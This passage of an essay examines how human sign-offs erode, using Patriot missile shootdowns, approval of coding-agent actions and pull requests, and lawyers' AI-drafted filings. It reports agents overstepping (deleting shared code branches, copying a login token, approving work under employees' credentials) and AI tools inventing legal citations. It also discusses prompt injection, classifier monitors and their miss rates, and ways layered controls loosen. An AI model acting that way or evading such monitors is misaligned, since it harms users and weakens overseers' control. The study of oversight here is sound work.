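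Hawley gives a different account, in which electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he had forgotten or did not know, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead.

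Hawley's version explains how an apparently routine order could kill someone. The standby arrangement was a workaround under which a command that sounded like preparation was in effect the decision to fire. The official version places more emphasis on agreement between the stations, but that agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed if the stations influenced one another or shared a cause of error, such as similar software, which can lead two batteries to make the same mistake about the same object.

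The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, which he thought unwarranted, while a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Both can be true if senior officers rejected the recommendation. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report, adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary did not specify which ones. The F/A-18 case may therefore involve a departure from written rules, unlike the Tornado case.

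### How the Army taught crews to trust the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes, because any target would probably be part of a nuclear attack. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

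This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control step by step. Anecdotal reports described near-misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent afterwards, much as the people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments felt safer after near-misses. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automation in air defence. He also urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious, but did not persuade them.

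By Hawley's account, the Army cut operators' training and reduced its crews' experience over the following decade. Standard assignment practices put inexperienced people in key posts and reassigned them before they became proficient. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says operators need several years of full-time work to reach even journeyman level.

The training they did get was largely what the Army's own inquiry called "rote drills". Crews practised a sequence until they could perform it reliably, and the Army judged their readiness by how well they did so. A crew could pass without ever having to decide that the screen was wrong. Meanwhile, successive upgrades had turned operators "by degrees" from people who controlled the engagement into people who supervised a computer. Supervising it required more understanding of the software, so the gap between the crews'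 skill and what they needed was widening.

Several operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the Army did not fully fix the problem in software upgrades or warn crews about it in training. Hawley reviewed two decades of test reports and human-factors assessments and found that people often dismissed such findings as isolated training issues to fix later, but mostly they did not fix them. Developers assumed, without testing it, that operators would compensate for classification errors, but the Army was teaching those operators that the system did not make such errors.

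The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found a similar history with the identification equipment. The Board said the encrypted mode had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as in many training exercises, and was puzzled that this had never led to a robust fix. Repeated failures had apparently come to be expected in exercises. This is close to normalization of deviance, although the Board's unclassified summary does not describe formal reviews like those in which NASA declared each failure acceptable.

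Hawley had warned the Army in advance, which gives him a stake in this explanation. But the British and American inquiries also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, and his evidence on test results comes from documents that predate the shootdowns. The claim that crews became less skilled is harder to check, because he cites cuts in training and experience but no measurements of crews' judgment over time.

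### Automation bias

Hawley calls the crews' error automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Operators with this bias may miss a problem because they assume the machine would have flagged it, or they may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* lists contributing factors that include users' trust in themselves and the system, misunderstandings of what the system can do, and the design of its interface.

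All of these seem to have been present in 2003, but that does not prove that bias caused the Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado. People show automation bias only when they give too little weight to other evidence they have. This crew had no wider picture of the airspace and no reply from the aircraft, but they could have waited or questioned the classification, as the Army later taught its trainees to do. The bias came partly from how the Army had prepared them, because they had learned to treat speed as the safe choice.

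A later operational test provides some evidence that the problem went beyond those crews. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software it had written partly to correct the faults found in Iraq. Hawley's team spent months watching a unit train for the test. The unit completed its scheduled training events but did not reach the required performance, and mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The results show that knowing about the 2003 shootdowns did not by itself make crews reliable supervisors, but not how much the software and the poor training each contributed, because the two were tested together.

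### Why rare errors are hard to catch

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People struggle to stay alert for something that almost never happens. When a system works correctly for long periods, they also get little practice at recognizing a fault.

The rarity of enemy missiles made this worse. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. Even if the software wrongly labelled only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile (a hypothetical rate), it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of its alarms would be false.

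Two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) were mistakes. But the United States had deployed up to 40 Patriot units, so most probably never engaged anything, and few crews can have learned from their own experience what a false alarm looked like.

People who search images for targets such as weapons in luggage also tend to miss a larger share of them when they are rare. This can happen even without fatigue. Suppose a checker gives each item a suspicion score. Sound items score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores overlap. The checker rejects every item that scores above a cut-off, and sets the cut-off to minimise the total number of missed faults and false alarms.

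If a fraction p of the items is faulty, the best cut-off is 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p). The cut-off rises as faults become rarer, because a suspicious-looking item is then more likely to be sound.

| Share of items that are faulty | Best cut-off | Faults missed | Faults caught per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 421 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 46 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 1 |

The checker is just as attentive and as able to tell good items from bad in all three rows. When only 1% of items are faulty, they miss nine faults in ten because they have learned, correctly, that nearly everything is fine. Improving the machine still reduces the number of faults that get through, but the checker contributes less and less as it improves.

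The result depends on treating both mistakes as equally bad. If a missed fault is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the best cut-off when 1% of items are faulty returns to 1.0. The checker then again misses only 16% of faults, but also wrongly rejects 16% of sound items. That is a good trade-off for some work, but a Patriot crew cannot accept it so easily, because rejecting a correct identification may let a missile hit the people they are defending.

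### What drift explains

Drift explains why the approval step had become so weak by 2003. The automatic mode went from something the Army advised against to normal practice, known faults persisted from one test to the next, and crews received less preparation for a harder job. Some of this was deliberate, such as the decision to keep using automatic mode after 1991, but apparently nobody decided that operators should stop exercising judgment.

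Drift explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado shootdown. If Hawley's account is right, bringing the launchers to ready would not have fired a missile had the system been in semi-automatic mode. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced overly broad criteria, an aircraft that sent no identification signal, and a gap in communications that had nothing to do with a slow change in habits. A more expert crew might have waited, but even experts could have fired with so little information and time.

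*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that studies of military accidents focus too much on what happens after a system enters service. Poor design can cause a crew to fail on its first day using a system. Contractors often develop military software in a fixed sequence and involve users only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

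Design and practice also combined to cause a failure in the 1991 war. A Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because its computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not give it priority because they assumed that crews would restart the computer often enough to keep the error small. That assumption was wrong, whether or not the crews had ever changed their practice.

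### Restoring the decision

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. This prevented another hasty launch, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval in time. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the arrangement was never tested.

The Army later added a Weapon Safe feature that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This gives them the second look that commanders had sought from the standby arrangement, without making "ready" mean "fire". The Army also accepted that the system could be wrong and added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but did not substantially lengthen it.

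American policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley complained that nobody had clearly defined it and that a "warm body" at the controls could satisfy it. In 2017 he reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had not trained for.

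## Human review of code written by AI

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, edits and runs software over many steps with limited human direction. Programmers who use one are somewhat like the Patriot crews, because software proposes an action and a person must allow it. The programmers usually have more time for each decision, but they make many more decisions. Researchers can therefore study how people approve an AI system's work during months of ordinary use, without waiting for an accident.

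### Permission prompts and pull requests

A programmer may have to approve an agent's work at two points. While the agent is working, it asks for permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the company's agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). When an agent finishes, its work goes into a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase, which someone reviews before merging.

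The two approvals guard against different dangers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's records in which agents deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Nobody would find either problem by reading the finished code. A pull request review can catch faulty code that the agent wrote without doing anything dangerous.

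*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) observes that the same developer often makes both decisions within one task, but that researchers have mostly studied them separately. Little is known about whether people who review code carefully are also careful with permission prompts.

### Does a 97% approval rate show carelessness?

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reported that the figure had reached 97% by August and took that as a sign that many people were approving by reflex.

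The approval rate alone can't establish this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused all the dangerous commands and no others would approve 99.9%, and someone who never read a prompt would approve 100%. Both figures are above 97%, so users must also be refusing commands for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

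The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose. This could explain why so few refused, but it explains the decline less well, because the stakes were equally low at the start of a session. People who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier than the rest from the start, which could account for some of the decline. The decline also took place within single sessions, whereas practical drift usually takes months. Anthropic published the result in support of a change to its product.

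According to The Decoder's report on longer-term data from Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the rise in automatic approval partly to "a steady accumulation of trust" and partly to users adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

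This trust may be warranted. Someone who has watched an agent complete hundreds of tasks has evidence about how it handles them, and may reasonably prefer to watch its progress and step in when something looks wrong. Users also seem to pay attention when they have something substantial to judge. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts.

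But drift would also produce more automatic approval. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Hundreds of good sessions are weak evidence about a command that might destroy data once in several thousand sessions. Interrupting the agent is too late if it has already deleted the data. Frequent objections also don't mean that users catch most problems. *SWE-chat* found that when people left all the coding to the agent, its changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by humans alone.

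Both processes probably occur, and the approval data cannot distinguish between them. The planted commands are the strongest evidence of carelessness, because they test whether a person would refuse a bad request.

Closer attention would solve only part of the problem, because many approval prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows any code in the script to run.

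On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new sessions on several of its paid plans. A separate AI model, the classifier, examines commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands planted in the study. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it missed 17%. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been approving every action carefully.

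The new default is not itself drift, because the company announced it and gave reasons, just as some hospital trusts openly allow one nurse to check some drugs. But many users had already stopped checking before the official procedure changed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

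### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on pull request review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

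By the end, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
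| Share reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold. People were not doing less review, since the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds. But the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one.

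Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything. Like a nurse's initials on a drug chart, a silent approval does not show whether the reviewer read the code carefully and found no problems or did not read it at all.

Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Human review had become thinner for the company's code in general, most of which was now AI-written.

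Some of this change was deliberate. Late in the study, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The study does not report whether anyone also decided that human reviewers should comment on a smaller share of the pull requests they approved.

### What a flat revert rate can show

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality by the measures they had. They describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

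The merge rate provides little information about quality because the reviewers help determine it. If they become less demanding, more bad code gets merged and the rate stays high. The revert rate is more useful because it depends on what happens after the merge. If the company had been merging a lot of obviously broken code, developers would probably have had to revert more of it.

But a change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. The revert rate misses security holes that nobody has found, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Much of the AI-written code was also only a few months old when the study ended, so problems that develop slowly had little time to appear. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that the growing number of pull requests can dilute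 the revert rate. Revert requests per developer increased, though by less than pull requests overall.

Weaker review might barely change the revert rate, even if developers found and reverted every serious flaw. Suppose developers revert 2% of changes, and one change in 10,000 contains a serious security flaw. If weaker review doubled the number of serious flaws, the revert rate would rise only from 2% to 2.01%. An organization that depends on review to stop rare disasters therefore can't use the revert rate to tell whether review still stops them.

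### Thirty minutes becomes fourteen

A reviewer who has five hours a day for reviews and receives ten changes can spend 30 minutes on each. If colleagues' output grows 2.09 times, as it did in the study, the reviewer receives about 21 changes and has about 14 minutes for each. Few people spend five hours a day on review, but the proportions are the same for one hour. The times below are invented and show one way a sensible person might make the cuts.

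| Part of the check | Minutes, with 10 changes a day | Minutes, with 21 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Read the description and see whether the automated tests passed | 4 | 4 |
| Read the changed lines | 12 | 8 |
| Read other code that the change could affect | 6 | 0 |
| Run the software and try unusual inputs | 5 | 0 |
| Write comments and read the replies | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 14 |

The reviewer first stops running the software and reading the code around the change. These steps take a long time and usually reveal no problems, and the approval looks the same without them. But they are how a reviewer would discover that a change that looks correct by itself breaks something elsewhere. The reviewer still reads the description and the test results because they are short and provide a reason to approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* discusses earlier research which found that developers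 who had trouble reviewing unfamiliar code from agents sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

The changes have also become longer. At the median sizes from the study, review time falls from about 21 seconds per changed line to about 8. This is the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off again, and some of Hollnagel's working rules apply directly, because the reviewer can now reason that an AI tool has already checked the code.

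Giving every change its original 30 minutes would take ten and a half hours. The reviewer could instead spend 30 minutes on each of the seven riskiest changes and about six on each of the other 14. This may be a better use of the time than spending 14 minutes on each change, if the reviewer can tell which changes are risky before reading them properly.

The reviewers whom He and colleagues studied may have done something similar. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers could have been focusing on the changes that needed attention, or they could have had time for only three proper reviews a month and approved the rest on trust. Someone would have to examine the changes they approved without comment to find out.

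### Evidence from other projects

The company may not be typical, because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had set a public target. Studies of public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, have found more mixed results.

According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that humans wrote with AI help received no explicit review before developers closed them. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members of the project did. This is surprising because a newcomer's code would normally seem to need more checking.

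But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that merging without review is a minority habit and is becoming less common for agents' pull requests. In the median project, almost no pull request went unreviewed. The study calculated a rate for each project before combining them, so that a few very large projects would not dominate the result. Pooling all pull requests instead can show that most go unreviewed even when most projects review nearly everything.

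The projects that skipped reviews seemed to choose which reviews to skip. They merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This looks more like a judgment about risk than carelessness. Treating tests as low-risk may still be a mistake, since later reviewers rely on them to show that other code works.

When people do review agents' work, they often discuss it at length. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, but that those from four of the five agents studied also drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. These findings and the reports of missing reviews could both be true if reviewers pass many simple changes quickly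 and spend longer on the rest.

The trend at leading open-source AI projects is closer to what happened at the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that these projects were producing more code while humans wrote fewer review comments per line. The comment rate was far lower for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Fewer comments per line does not necessarily mean worse review, because AI-written code can be wordier without being more complicated.

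Reviewers may also be losing some of the skill they need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code. The developers were learning something new, so experienced reviewers may be less affected, but those reviewers will eventually retire and be replaced by people who learned with AI.

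All these studies assume that an approval under a person's name came from that person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology start-up where coding agents worked through employees' accounts, and some approvals were submitted under a person's credentials. The company used its review step as compliance evidence, but an auditor counting approvals would have struggled to tell which decisions a human had made, whereas a nurse's initials show that a second nurse was present, even if the check was primed.

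### Four ways that review could weaken

Permission prompts and pull request reviews are only two of the safeguards around an agent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how the safeguards might weaken together at a generic company that develops advanced AI and uses a coding agent on its own software. One of their methods was Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis, which divides work into activities, called functions, and traces how ordinary variation in one affects the others. Their model has six functions:

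- A developer gives the agent a task, oversees it and submits a pull request.
- The agent writes and runs code.
- Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer determine whether the code is merged and deployed.
- A monitoring system, with some human help, examines the agent's sessions for signs of trouble.
- Platform engineers provide computing power, network access and logging.
- Safety staff and managers set permissions, review requirements and alert thresholds.

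The human reviewer's decision to merge depends on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, and the company's review rules. The monitor's risk score should help too, but monitoring happens after a session ends, so the code may already be merged when the score arrives.

Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns by which such a system could become less safe without any part of it failing. In the first, the controls loosen together. Managers grant exceptions to permissions, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the review rules stay the same while the number of pull requests grows. Each of these makes sense on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce safety.

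If three independent controls each miss 10% of dangerous changes, together they miss one in 1,000. If each loosens until it misses 30%, together they miss 27 in 1,000. Tripling each control's miss rate therefore lets through 27 times as many dangerous changes. If the controls also come to miss the same problems, together they could miss up to 300 in 1,000.

The second pattern is sudden. The company replaces the model behind its agent, and the new model behaves differently, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. The monitoring may therefore become inadequate overnight, even though nobody's practice has drifted. Developers may also extend their trust in the old model to the new one without evidence that it is as reliable.

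In the third pattern, AI-written code becomes the baseline. The agent reads the existing codebase before adding to it, and over months more of its tests, documentation and examples come from earlier sessions. If the agent tends to make a particular mistake, the tests that should catch it can contain the same mistake. This resembles the paper mill, where each review of the pump started from the vibration level the previous review had accepted.

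The fourth pattern, the software equivalent of the nurses' primed check, comes from the explanation that the agent submits with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code fits it without asking whether the approach was right. This could happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

Anthropic's work on its classifier offers some indirect support for this last pattern. The company hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a dangerous command. When engineers included those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on their test of overstepping agents. The reviewer was an AI judging commands, so the result is only suggestive about humans reading code.

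The evidence for the other patterns is weaker. Claude Code users have written more permissive rules over time, and human review covered a smaller share of the code at the company that He and colleagues studied. These findings come from different groups of people, and neither shows several controls loosening together in one organization.

Functional resonance analysis is meant for work-as-done, which requires watching people work. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had only public documents, which describe work-as-imagined. They also used a language model to suggest some of the candidate patterns. They therefore identify what a company should look for in its own records and propose indicators for it, but they do not show that any company has these problems. They also assume that the agent is not deliberately trying to evade its controls.

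### Is the absence of harm being read as safety?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that companies have come to treat the output of language models as reliable despite good reasons not to. A model can make mistakes on its own, and it is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Rehberger therefore thinks systems should treat everything a model produces as untrusted and check it before it can do damage.

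He sees companies moving the other way. They let agents take actions with real consequences, it usually goes well, and they reduce human oversight because "it worked last time", so temporary shortcuts become the new baseline. He says organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The programmer Simon Willison quoted this passage approvingly and, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm that made headlines.

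The comparison with Challenger is loose in one respect, because NASA started from a strict standard for the O-rings and Rehberger does not identify a comparable standard that AI companies once met. Some may never have treated model output as untrusted, in which case they started with a bad practice instead of drifting into it. His essay fits Claude Code's permission prompts better, because users originally had to approve every command and many stopped reading the requests.

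His point about evidence is stronger, and in one way the problem is worse for software than it was for the shuttle. Attackers deliberately look for weak systems, whereas cold weather exposed the shuttle's weak joints by chance. A year without a successful attack may mean only that nobody has found it worthwhile to try, and the risk can rise quickly once somebody does. Rehberger notes that agents have already wiped a production database and formatted hard drives. Like the burned O-rings, these incidents are more informative than the many sessions that ended well.

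Besides counting uneventful sessions, Anthropic has since commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its newer models with automatic checking on. Repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent. If each scenario is counted once, the calculation used for the shuttle puts the success rate of such attacks below about 4%, rather than the limit of about 0.4% it would give if all 720 attempts were independent. The evaluators had also developed the attacks against an older model, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting them until one worked on the current version.

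## Lawyers' signatures on court filings drafted with AI

Judges can fine lawyers, suspend them or remove them from a case for signing filings that cite nonexistent decisions, whereas programmers seldom face personal penalties for approving faulty pull requests. AI drafting tools produce such citations, known as hallucinations, with plausible case names and page numbers. Checking whether a case exists is also much easier than reviewing code. If personal liability can keep a sign-off from becoming a formality, it should do so for court filings.

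### What the signature certifies

In US federal courts, a lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every written motion. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. The signer does not guarantee that every line is correct. Bankruptcy courts have a nearly identical rule. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, notes that the signer is still responsible for this inquiry when a citation comes from a research tool sold to lawyers.

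A citation normally gives the volume and page where a court's opinion appears, so anyone with a good case database can look it up quickly. In Schlichter v. Kennedy, a California lawyer blamed clerical errors for four false citations and claimed to have checked them. The appeal judges did not believe him. They wrote that if he had searched by volume and page, he would have discovered that the cases did not exist, as he did when he searched after the court's order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025) reprints this part of the opinion.

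Other errors take longer to find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that a case can be real and still not support the argument, or not contain the words quoted from it. Someone has to read the opinion to discover this.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the checking. They planted errors in excerpts from old legal briefs. Their best system, an agent running GPT-5, caught 84% of the errors in the full test set, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were right, was only 55%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its warnings were false. However, according to their blog post *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, it caught every citation to a case that did not exist.

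### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the most profitable law firms in the world and advises OpenAI on using AI safely. On 9 April 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

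Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring group, learned of the errors on Thursday 16 April and wrote to Judge Martin Glenn that Saturday. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reprints most of the letter. The list of corrections attached to it ran to three single-spaced pages, according to David Lat's *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*

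The firm required its lawyers to verify anything an AI tool produced and trained them to do so. Dietderich wrote that the people preparing the motion had not followed the policy. The firm also had a general process for reviewing citations, but it missed the invented ones, along with other mistakes that seemed at least partly human. Dietderich did not explain why either safeguard had failed, and the firm did not name the lawyers responsible.

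The human mistakes suggest that the citation review was not working well for this motion, even apart from AI. The lawyers using the AI tool and the citation reviewers may each have relied on the other, as two nurses sharing a check can, but the letter doesn't show whether they did. The emergency motion presumably also left both groups less time.

The published evidence makes it hard to call this drift. The firm re-read its other filings in the case and found clerical errors but none it attributed to AI, which fits a single lapse. However, a filing can be free of AI errors even if nobody checked it, because the lawyers did not use AI or because the AI's citations happened to be right. To look for drift, the firm would have to find out what its lawyers had done with earlier AI drafts.

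Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm submitted a corrected motion and told the judge it was considering changes to its training and review. Legal Cheek's account from the same month mentions no penalty from the court.

A court filing has an opponent who gains by finding mistakes in it, a safeguard that most sign-offs lack. Nurses giving doses on a children's ward, for example, have no such opponent. But opponents also miss mistakes. Lat notes that Boies Schiller had filed AI errors the year before, and later failed to catch some in a filing by another firm on its own side. According to an ABA Journal article excerpted by Currier (2026), judges have started to criticize lawyers who do not report fake citations in an opponent's filing, and in at least two cases have refused them legal fees or other relief.

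### A count of the people who got caught

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, began collecting court decisions in April 2025 that found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. His database listed 99 cases in May 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI 'hallucinations' are a growing problem for the legal profession*; Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

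The total can only grow, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would end at about 200. But some of the fall is probably due to a delay in recording. Charlotin's total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, while the fourth quarter had only 117 cases, so at least 33 of the additions must have been decisions from earlier quarters. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more cases.

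Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

None of these numbers gives the rate at which lawyers sign filings without checking them. Charlotin told Hiltzik, "I can only cover cases where people got caught." A case is counted only if someone notices the error and a judge then writes about it. Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, either. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the US cases then in the database by about 40 million lawsuits and gets one in 41,000. But many of those lawsuits may have involved no AI, and some may never have needed a brief that cited case law.

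The count could even fall while lawyers were checking less. Suppose lawyers draft 10,000 briefs with AI in a year and sign 30% of them without checking. If 5% of drafts contain an invented case and courts notice half of the unchecked briefs that do, the database gains 75 entries. The next year, better AI cuts the share of drafts with an invented case to 1%, and lawyers respond by leaving 50% unchecked. The database then gains only 25 entries. These numbers are made up, but lawyers do have less incentive to check as the tools improve, because each check is less likely to find anything.

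### Ignorance, a lapse or a habit

Many of the cases are not drift, because someone who has never learned to check a citation has no good practice to move away from. Liu and colleagues write that people without lawyers are often unaware that AI can invent court cases, and that they lack access to commercial legal databases.

Ignorance may also explain how the best-known case began. In Mata v. Avianca, decided in June 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that when their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. Ignorance became a much weaker explanation for lawyers' conduct after the case was publicized.

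Repeated errors after training are better evidence of a habit. Charlotin records that in Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District, a federal court in Mississippi identified five other cases in which the same firm or attorney had admitted misusing AI, although the attorneys had attended legal training. In December 2025 the judge removed the attorneys from the case, fined them and ordered an audit of all their past filings. The audit was sensible because a habit of not checking would also affect filings in which nobody had noticed a problem. The five earlier cases show that the problem persisted, but not that it developed gradually.

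Some lawyers sign drafts they have not read. In Garner v. Kadince, a Utah case from May 2025, a lawyer filed, without reviewing it, a draft that a law clerk had prepared with ChatGPT (the case is listed in Charlotin's database). The firm had no AI policy at the time, so its practice had no written AI rule to drift from, but the lawyer still had the ordinary duty to check what he signed.

Relying on someone else's draft was less dangerous before AI. A clerk who wanted to cite a case normally had to find it first, so the supervisor could assume it existed and focus on whether it was relevant. Liu and colleagues say that invented citations were rare then. An AI tool can write a citation without finding any case, so a quick signature that was once fairly safe can now be much riskier, even if the supervisor signs just as before. In Snook's terms, a local habit that had caused little trouble no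 longer suited the conditions.

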